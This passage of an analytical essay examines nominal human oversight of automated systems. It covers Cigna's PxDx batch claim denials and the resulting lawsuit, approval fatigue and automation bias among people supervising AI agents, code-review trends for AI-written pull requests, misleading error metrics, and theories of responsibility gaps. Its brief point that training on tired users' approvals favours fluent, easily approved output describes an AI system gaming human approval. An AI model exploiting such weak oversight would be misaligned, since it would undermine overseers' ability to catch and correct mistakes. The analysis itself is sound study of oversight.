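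The agency with 10,089 entries could reach a similar position by raising its threshold. The first row below repeats the example, and the other rows use invented but plausible rates for higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Offenders listed | False alarms | Misses | Correct entries | Checkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 9,999 | 10 | 0.9 percent | 140 |
| Medium | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | 6 percent | 15 |
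| High | 30 | 100 | 70 | 23 percent | 2 |
| Very high | 20 | 50 | 80 | 29 percent | 1 |

One person can check the shortest list in full, but it leaves out 80 of the 100 offenders. Raising the threshold from low to medium takes about 9,000 innocent people off the list, along with 30 offenders.

With a small staff, some of the offenders lost by raising the threshold would not have been checked anyway. Fifteen people can check about 1,080 entries a day. If they picked entries at random from the longest list, they would reach only about 10 of its 90 offenders. With the medium threshold, they could check the whole list, including all 60 offenders on it. If the police act only on checked entries, the medium threshold would therefore lead them to more offenders. Checking the longest list from the highest probability down would have much the same effect.

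Either method relies on the system's own ranking, and a ranking by probability ignores how serious each crime is. In Asimov's story, the entry for the destruction of Multivac starts at 12.3 percent. A threshold of 15 percent for every crime would remove it from the list, although Othman's assistant thinks failing to stop this crime would be close to the end of the world. An agency can set a separate threshold for each crime, lower for those that would do more harm if missed. It then has to accept more false alarms for the worst crimes, which are often also the rarest, and find staff to check them.

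## What happens when people must approve more than they can read?

An organisation with too few checkers can still require a person to sign every entry. Its records then show complete coverage, even if the people signing didn't examine most of the entries. American health insurers have a reason to do this, because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the insurer pays for the doctor's time.

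### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a claims system used by Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. According to internal documents that the reporters reviewed, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account.

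PxDx uses a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each test or treatment. Software checks each claim against the list and flags it for denial if the diagnosis does not match. A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, then signs the denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

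The doctors were in much the same position as an overseer with a long report, because they were responsible for a machine's output but had little time to examine it. Their software is simpler than Multivac or the burglary system, though, because it does not predict anything.

Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, the pace assumed for Gulliman's checkers, it would take 25,000 hours, or about two months for 100 doctors who do nothing else for six hours a day. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to a Cigna spreadsheet. That is about 40 hours of work at the reported average speed, and nearly seven years at five minutes a claim. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

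The system also changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a medical director reviewed it. At that cost, paying for a cheap test was less expensive than denying it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If the former executives were right, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing these claims individually.

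Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of the denials. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then sought an external review. Seven months after the test, a doctor who did not work for Cigna read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

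One reversal cannot show how many of the other denials were wrong. Appeals are a poor guide too, because few people make them. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If a tenth of the 300,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed them at that rate, Cigna would have received appeals for only 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by patients who later sued, puts the appeal rate lower, at roughly 0.2 percent, but its source covers marketplace insurance plans in general, not PxDx denials.

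Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after the patient has received care, so they determine only who pays.

### The case in court

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They allege that Cigna's plans promised a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director", but that an algorithm decided while doctors signed the denials in batches. The patients want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way.

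Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had kept to the plans because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument on 31 March 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he wrote that Cigna was reading the plan as if an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language.

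He let the plaintiffs pursue their claims that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty, meaning its duty to run the plans in the members' interest, and their claims under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claim for the benefits themselves because they had not identified the plan terms entitling them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna said it had not used PxDx on their insurance claims. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible legal claim, so the ruling does not establish that the doctors failed to review anything.

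In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the paragraph containing the figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds. It admitted using PxDx to facilitate payment for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In the later *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said that its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but did not give another.

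The dispute is partly about what the doctors had to decide. If they only had to confirm that a diagnosis code was missing from a list, a glance might be enough, but the software had already checked this, so a doctor's signature added little. If they had to judge whether a particular patient needed a particular test, they would need more than a few seconds and often the patient's file. A more accurate figure for the average time would not settle the case on its own.

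The case has not reached trial. In August 2026 the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to file their brief for class certification. Certification would allow them to sue on behalf of the whole group. By the time of the filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The filing names two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. A similar case against Cigna, *Snyder*, is proceeding in Connecticut, and the lawyers are questioning Cigna's witnesses once for both cases.

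### How often should a reviewer disagree?

One way to look for nominal oversight is to count how often reviewers overrule the machine. Nobody has published this figure for Cigna's PxDx system. Cigna's spreadsheet recorded how many cases each doctor handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved.

The Austrian officials who check airline passenger records rejected more than 99.8 percent of their software's hits, according to EDRi's figures. This suggests that they were not approving everything the software produced. But the people they were looking for are so rare that nearly all the hits were bound to be wrong, so a high rejection rate should be expected. The figures do not show whether the officials also rejected some true matches.

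An override rate is hard to interpret without some idea of how often the machine is wrong. Suppose that a share *e* of its outputs are mistaken. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the mistaken outputs, but also spoils a share *w* of the sound ones by changing them when they were right. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

In the example of Gulliman's report, 2 percent of the 75,000 entries contained a mistake, and a full staff of checkers found four fifths of them, so they would correct 1,200 entries. If they also wrongly changed 1 percent of the 73,500 correct entries, they would add 735 mistakes, and the report would still be better for their work. If they wrongly changed 5 percent, they would add 3,675 mistakes, more than they corrected, and the Board would do better not to have the report checked.

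| Share of entries with a mistake | Mistakes corrected | Share of sound entries that checkers can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 12,000 | 20 percent |
| 2 percent | 1,200 | 1.6 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 120 | 0.16 percent |

As the machine gets better, its reviewers have to be more careful about overruling it, so a low override rate can be correct. If 2 percent of entries are mistaken, a perfect reviewer would overrule 2 percent of them, and a reviewer who never looked would overrule 0 percent. An official who saw only those two rates might think the difference unimportant, although it amounts to 1,500 mistakes a day.

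Reviewers are more likely to meet the condition if they have information that the machine lacks. The external reviewer in van Terheyden's case had his medical record, which confirmed the deficiency. The doctors who signed PxDx denials did not see the patients' records, and two of them told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. They would probably have reached the same result if they had spent five minutes on the same two codes. More information is not always enough, since the second Cigna doctor, who handled the appeal, referred to van Terheyden's records and still upheld the denial.

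### Why reviewers stop checking

Even reviewers who have the right information may not use it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews why this happens with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask the user for permission along the way. The user is supposed to judge each request, but requests are frequent and most are harmless. Users develop what the paper calls "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

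One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Anchoring makes this worse, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. A police officer in the burglary town who reads "15 percent" and then opens the file may take an old shoplifting charge as confirmation, when he might otherwise have thought it irrelevant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's. This gives an independent judgment but doesn't reduce the load, because the reviewer has to study every case from the beginning.

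Another cause is complacency. People watch a system less closely when it usually works, and their vigilance declines when nothing happens for a long time. When mistakes are rare, neither checkers nor their supervisor would quickly notice that the checkers had become careless. If 2 percent of Gulliman's entries are faulty, a checker who examines 72 a day meets about 1.4 faulty ones a day. If only 0.02 percent are faulty, the checker meets one about every 69 working days. Someone who approved everything unread would then be right 99.98 percent of the time, and their results could match a careful colleague's for months. This arithmetic does not show that people become careless when mistakes are rare.

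Reviewers who do look often take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who supervised AI coding agents. The programmers trusted the agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and are often reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the fault. Multivac's staff made a similar mistake when they reran the Manners calculation on the same files and took the result as a check.

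Finally, automation can take away the practice reviewers need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system can do by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared to intervene when the system fails. If the burglary town's officers follow the list for ten years, a new recruit may never learn how to decide where to patrol without it. He could still sign the entries, but he would have little knowledge of his own to help him question them.

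These causes need different remedies. Shorter shifts may help a tired reviewer, but they will not give a new recruit experience. An expert with plenty of practice can still anchor on a number on the screen.

Managers can look for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving the same share, and whether they disagree with the system less as the cases get harder. Neither sign is conclusive, since reviewers may also get faster with experience or disagree less because the system has improved. Tracking reviewers this way is also workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a case open without reading it.

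### Does supervising a machine make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They report no experiment of their own, and the studies they review support some parts of the claim better than others.

The evidence for fatigue is largely self-reported. Programmers say that approving an agent's steps is stultifying and that they feel distant from the code they have to review. As evidence for loss of skill, the paper cites studies that found weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise abnormalities with sustained AI use. It also cites what it calls initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had decreased brain connectivity.

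Much of this research concerns people who use AI to do their own work. Someone who lets a language model write an essay loses practice at writing, but an overseer may never have done the machine's work, and may even learn about it by checking. The evidence makes it plausible that long use of AI weakens abilities an overseer needs, but it does not yet show how much supervising reduces an overseer's ability to catch mistakes. Researchers could measure this by planting known mistakes in the output during an overseer's first weeks and again a year later, then comparing how many the overseer caught each time.

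The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour that kind of output, which is easier to approve without thinking. The burglary system could develop a similar problem if its supplier treated every entry an officer had signed as a correct prediction, because signatures on unread entries would then count as evidence that the system was accurate.

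Critics may reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a long sequence that is still running. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and records would solve the problem, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

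### How programmers review code written by AI

Code review offers a partial test of whether people adapt, because it leaves a record of who approved what. Some of that record suggests that people do adapt. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked how often software projects merged pull requests without any review. Early in the period, projects merged over half of the pull requests from AI agents this way. By February 2026 that share had fallen to roughly 12 percent, slightly below the share of about 14 percent for pull requests from people.

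Projects also seem to have chosen which AI changes to leave unreviewed. Among projects that merged some AI changes without review, the unreviewed share was 69 percent for changes to tests, 41 percent for changes that reorganised existing code, and 25 percent for bug fixes. For changes written by people, it ranged only from 8 to 14 percent. The paper interprets this as sorting by perceived risk. If so, the programmers focused their review on the changes they thought riskier, as an overloaded agency should, although a faulty test can also let other faults through.

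Reviewers often give AI-written code more attention than human-written code when they do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four out of five agents received more comments on average than those written by people.

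The evidence on speed is mixed. The same study found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average. Careless approval might explain this, but so could programmers giving some agents simpler tasks. At the software company described in the previous section, He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. After the company set its productivity target, the AI-labelled ones received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging. They were no less likely to receive a human review.

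These comparisons can miss a decline that affects all code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* measured human comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46 percent for those that showed no trace of it. People still reviewed nearly the same share of the second group, so formal review coverage held up even as comments declined.

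Reviewers may leave fewer comments because the code has improved or because an automated reviewer has already raised the obvious points, so the fall in comments does not prove that review got worse. But a study that only compares AI code with human code from the same month would not show the fall, because it affected both. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests to handle may give the AI-written ones more attention than the human-written ones, but give both less than before.

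People have adapted in that they review more of the AI's work than they did at first and appear to choose what to leave out. Programmers also have advantages that Gulliman lacks. They can run the code, and they usually know the project from working on it. They can also reverse a bad change the next day, whereas Joseph Manners had already been taken into custody by the time anyone understood his entry.

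### What a flat error rate shows

The most encouraging evidence comes from He and colleagues' company, where human review declined, as the previous section described, but the usual indicators of quality barely changed. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there.

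If the less thorough review had let through many obvious faults, some of these numbers should have changed. But a slower decline might not show up in them, because each indicator has a weakness.

The merge rate reflects what reviewers approve, so it would stay high or even rise if they began to approve everything without reading it. It therefore does not measure whether they are approving the right things.

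Reversals are better evidence because they depend on what happens later. But a reversal happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. The share of pull requests that are reversed can also stay stable or fall while the number of reversals grows. Reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests as a whole rose to 1.8 times, so the share fell. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that the AI had introduced.

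The reversal rate can be very misleading. For example, if a company doubles its output and its reversal rate stays at 2 percent, the changes could be getting worse while people notice a smaller share of the faults, or getting better while people notice a larger share.

| | Before | After, if quality falls | After, if quality improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a fault | 100 | 400 | 100 |
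| Share of faults noticed and reversed | 20 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| Changes reversed | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Reversal rate | 2 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Faulty changes still in use | 80 | 360 | 60 |

The company cannot tell from the reversal rate which version it is in. It would also need to estimate how many faults people miss, for instance by having someone thoroughly examine a random sample of the merged changes. The first version is a real possibility when review becomes less careful, because the people who understand the code well enough to notice a fault later are often those who reviewed it carefully at the time.

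Cigna would have the same difficulty if it judged PxDx by its appeal rate. A steady rate of 5 percent could mean that the denials were as sound as before, or that patients were no more willing than before to spend seven months disputing a $350 bill.

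## Can the official fairly be held accountable for the outcome?

Suppose one of the 75,000 entries in Gulliman's report gives Clara Reed a 14 percent chance of committing fraud. Her file contains another woman's debts, but nobody notices until officers have held Reed in a cell overnight. Gulliman accepted the report that morning and never saw her entry. If Reed says he should be held accountable, she could mean several things.

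| Kind of accountability | What Reed could ask for | What it normally depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | An explanation from Gulliman of why officers detained her | Whether she is entitled to ask him |
| Blame | A judgment that he behaved badly | Whether he was at fault |
| Liability | Money, or his dismissal | What the law or his contract provides |
| Duty to put things right | A corrected file, and a search for others with the same mistake | Whether he has the power to do it |

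An official can owe one of these without owing the others. A government may compensate Reed even though no individual was at fault, and Gulliman could resign without explaining anything to her.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides responsibility in a similar way. It discusses compensation under blame and adds a duty to prevent harm. For public officials, it adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. An official must explain and justify his conduct to a forum, which can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. This definition combines answerability with the threat of a penalty. Keeping the two separate makes Gulliman's case clearer, because his best excuse works much better against blame than against a request for an explanation.

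### The argument for excusing him

People are to blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it. Nobody can read the whole report, so Gulliman could not have foreseen or prevented what happened to Reed and is not to blame for it.

Matthias defends the principle behind this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. One of his examples is a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. A sandstorm blocks the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and Matthias thinks nobody else is responsible either, so society bears the loss.

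The argument is sound for Reed's own entry. Even if Gulliman had checked entries all day, he would have had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching hers. But he may still be to blame for the arrangement that left it unchecked.

A driver who covers his windscreen is still to blame if he hits a pedestrian he couldn't see. Gulliman is likewise to blame for his ignorance if he knew, or should have known, that people would suffer from the lack of checks, and he could reasonably have done something about it. He inherited the arrangement and is only in his fourth week, so he deserves little blame now, but he will deserve more by the end of the year. He would have a much better excuse if he had asked for more checkers, been refused, and told the public how much of the report went unchecked. If he can change nothing, he has to decide whether to stay in the post. Staying might be right if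 his successor would care even less.

The argument also leaves out some of what Gulliman knew. He could foresee that officers would detain people like Clara Reed, even though he could not foresee that they would detain her. If 2 percent of the entries contain a mistake, the report has 1,500 faulty entries a day. Matthias gives little weight to this kind of knowledge. In a footnote he says that a statistic such as "97% of elevators" working almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. No statistic could have shown Gulliman that he should look at Reed's file, but anyone who decides how many checkers to hire is also deciding what error rate to accept. A car maker who knows that one brake in a thousand will fail is responsible for selling the cars, even if he does not know who will drive them.

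Gulliman may also control the checking even though he has no control over most entries. He could, for example, order officers to confirm a person's identity and debts before detaining them for fraud. Matthias says that supervising a machine can be impossible "in principle or for economic reasons", and discusses software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to verify every diagnosis there would defeat the software's purpose, but a pathologist in another city could still re-examine a hundred slides a month. When supervision is impossible for economic reasons, somebody has usually decided that it costs too much, and that person controlled the decision even if the overseer did not.

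Gulliman's control over the checking is no reason to blame him for mistakes that the checkers would have missed anyway. Suppose he had the money for 104 checkers and never hired them. They would have had only an 8 percent chance of catching the mistake in Reed's entry, so his neglect probably made no difference to her. But they would have found about 120 mistakes a day, so even if few of those entries led to an arrest, his neglect would almost certainly have harmed somebody within a few months. He would be to blame for exposing thousands of people to a risk, although none of them could show that he caused their arrest.

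### Answering without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that a person can be answerable for harm without being at fault. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. The driver would still behave badly if he dismissed the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what happened and tell them what care he took.

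In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He distinguishes this from strict liability in law, under which people may have to pay or be punished whatever their state of mind. Proof that the driver took care would clear him of blame, but it would not be a defence against strict liability, and he would still owe the parents an answer.

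Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who has a reason to take the children to the beach, but doesn't, still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener applies this to obligations to prevent harm. The driver cannot undo the accident, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. For Gulliman, the next best thing would also include correcting Reed's file, so the argument also supports a duty to put things right.

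The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees about the driver because he holds that people are answerable for what reflects their judgment, and the driver's judgment was not at fault. Kiener concedes that his own argument is not conclusive. A critic could say that the driver owes the parents sympathy and help but is not answerable to them. The disagreement matters less for a public official, who has accepted a job that includes answering questions.

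Gulliman clearly had an obligation to guard against wrongful detention, but it is less clear that he caused Reed's. Kiener counts even a minor contribution, but not the presence of a backup who never had to act. If the officers would have detained her whoever was chairman, and Gulliman's acceptance of the report changed nothing, he may not have contributed at all. He would then fall outside Kiener's condition because his oversight was nominal, which would be a perverse result. But Kiener offers this condition as one sufficient ground for answerability, so there can be others. Bovens's definition provides one by tying the obligation to the official's relationship with a forum, so the chairman has to answer to the public because he holds the office.

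Kiener suggests that the lorry driver might say, "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control." Gulliman could not honestly say this if he had never tried to find out how many entries were wrong. Even if he never read Reed's entry, he should be able to tell her why officers may detain someone on a probability of 14 percent, what they have to check first, how many entries nobody checks, and what he has changed since her arrest.

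Some officials could not explain the outcome even if they wanted to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems have moved discretion from officials who met citizens in person to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. An official who signs a contract without a right to such explanations can be to blame if he later cannot explain the outcome.

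### Does a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

Matthias's article is best known for its argument about machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual specifies what the machine will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for what happens unless the machine fails to work as specified, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

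A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of office tower lifts that learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had altered their own settings since delivery. A better programmer could not have removed the error in advance either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that there is a *responsibility gap*, a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to be responsible for. Society could close the gap by giving up such machines, but he thinks this is unrealistic.

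A crime prediction system that learns could create the same difficulty. If it began last night to treat debt as a much stronger sign of fraud, Gulliman could not have learned of the change from any manual. But Reed was arrested because of a mixed-up file, a mistake clerks can also make with a cardboard index. Volume can make responsibility hard to locate even when the machine learns nothing. Cigna's PxDx only compares codes with a list, but it is hard to say who is responsible for a denial that a doctor signed in about a second. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies created gaps in blame before learning machines existed. They think AI makes the problem worse by adding more participants and making decisions harder to explain.

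Several philosophers reject Matthias's conclusion or find it less alarming than he does. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that pessimists who want to halt the technology and optimists who hope to bridge the gap both wrongly assume that technology has created one. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that gaps occur but argues that some are welcome.

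Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss another reply, by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same can be acceptable for AI, provided its makers reduce the risk, both overall and for each person, as far as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes agreement on what reasonable care means. Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about what the standards should be for an AI system.

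Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible". Kiener writes about answerability, while Matthias's argument is most persuasive about blame. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for what a careful team could not have predicted, although several of its members owe the victim an explanation. This distinction does not fully resolve the disagreement, because Matthias also counts being able to explain oneself as a meaning of responsibility. But a chairman can explain why officers acted on Reed's 14 percent even without knowing why the machine produced that figure.

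### Many hands and one name

Many people contributed to Reed's night in the cell. A clerk merged two files, a programmer wrote software that let the clerk do so without comparing birth dates, an analyst set the threshold for action, and an officer made the arrest. Others decided how many checkers to pay for. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. As Braham and van Hees quote him, so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for it.

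One common response is to hold the person at the top, here Gulliman, responsible for everything. Another is to hold the whole organisation responsible. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to examine officials individually, asking what each one caused and whether each acted voluntarily, and to test their excuses on both points. The clerk might say that his screen did not show birth dates, which is a good excuse if true. The officer might say that he was following an order, which is a weaker excuse if he had an hour to telephone Reed's bank and didn't.

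Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that "many hands" can describe. In a responsibility void, nobody involved is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, the people responsible are not all responsible for the same features of the outcome. Responsibility in Reed's case looks fragmented. The officer is responsible for arresting her without checking, and Gulliman for the lack of a rule requiring the officer to check. Reed may find this as frustrating as a void, because nobody accepts responsibility for the whole night.

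Kiener is less willing to divide responsibility. Like the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he denies that each additional responsible person leaves less responsibility for the others. If two people shoot the same victim and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible. People who contribute only part of the cause may have a weaker obligation to answer, but they still have one. Kiener admits that having so many responsible people is difficult to handle in practice. If eight people each owe Reed an explanation, each can tell her to ask one of the others.

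This is a good reason to name one official. Gulliman can be required to collect the explanations and give Reed an answer that covers what his subordinates did. But the public may then assume that whoever answers for a mistake also made it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system, usually the nearest human operator, can take the blame when it fails. Elish calls this misplaced blame a *moral crumple zone* because it protects the reputation of the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

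Her first case is the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After a blockage in the pipes, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from a different tank. That tank stayed full, and they shut off the remaining emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming mainly human error, although the plant's managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running.

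The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning returned whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus had already started replacing these sensors, but not on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish also points to the certification rules, under which an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can have failed in such an accident.

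The operators plainly made mistakes in both cases, and Elish does not claim otherwise. She objects that attention to their mistakes hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. She also describes a case without a crumple zone, that of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not have seen that the machine was malfunctioning. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often operators take undeserved blame.

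The officer, not Gulliman, is the person closest to Reed's arrest. If the Board dismisses the officer and changes nothing else, he has served as a crumple zone. Gulliman could become one too, because his name is on the report. If he resigns after a scandal and a new chairman takes over the same six inches of paper with the same number of checkers, Reed may be satisfied that someone was held responsible, but the next person with a mixed-up file will be no safer.

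### Credit for a fall in crime

Gulliman is in the opposite position with the 8 percent fall in the daily lists, for which he expects voters to reward him. Asimov attributes the fall to a generation that has grown up believing nobody can outsmart Multivac, so fewer people even intend to commit a crime. That process began long before Gulliman took office.

If blame requires control and knowledge, credit should too. Gulliman cannot consistently tell Reed that events were beyond his control and tell voters that he reduced crime. Claiming the credit gives him little ground for complaint if voters also judge him by results when crime goes up, but it does not make him responsible for her arrest.

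Judging chairmen by results often means judging their luck. There were eight murders during the previous chairman's term and five during the term before that. If the true risk was the same in both terms, with an average of 6.5 murders, and the murders were independent, the two totals would still differ by three or more nearly half the time. A voter who preferred the earlier chairman for his record would have had very little evidence that he was better.

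Undeserved credit also gives Gulliman a reason not to look closely. An audit might find that the list is shorter partly because the system failed to predict some events, and he would then lose some of that credit. He celebrates the number of entries on the lists, which his own staff can reduce by leaving one off.

### What Gulliman's threat encourages

If a single first-degree murder happens, Gulliman tells Othman, "I'll have your hide." A threat like this affects which predictions the staff act on. For the burglary town, the best threshold for acting was *c* / (*c* + *m*), where *c* is the harm of a needless visit and *m* the harm of a missed crime. If Othman thinks only of his own career, he loses his job over a missed murder and loses nothing over a needless arrest. His *c* and his threshold are then both zero, so it is in his interest to detain anyone with the slightest chance of committing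 murder.

The threat did not cause the staff to hide the Manners entry, which was already missing from the list on Gulliman's desk when he made the threat. Othman and Leemy expect him to panic and get in the way, and they do not seem afraid of punishment. Othman says that if they fail, nobody will care what happens to them, because they will be part of the general catastrophe. The threat therefore has the least effect on them when the danger is greatest. It does confirm their low opinion of him, since Leemy complains that the chairman is worried about "just a lousy murder or two".

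Othman and Leemy put off telling Gulliman, the chairman, about the emergency until there is almost nothing left for him to decide. At a probability of 12.3 percent, they decide to handle the matter themselves. At 17.3 percent, Leemy asks whether to inform Gulliman, but Othman wants to try something more drastic first. At 22.4 percent, Manners is under arrest and they still have not told Gulliman. Othman goes to him only after seeing the directions that Multivac gave the boy, when he can think of no way out. Gulliman asks why he was not told at once, and Othman answers with a half-truth, saying the matter was so unprecedented that they wanted to explore it before putting it on record.

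### Does accountability make people check more carefully?

The experimental evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability on two groups of people and, as their title indicates, found that it helped. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites later experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and by Shah and Bliss (2017) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins also notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and that surprisingly little involves automation.

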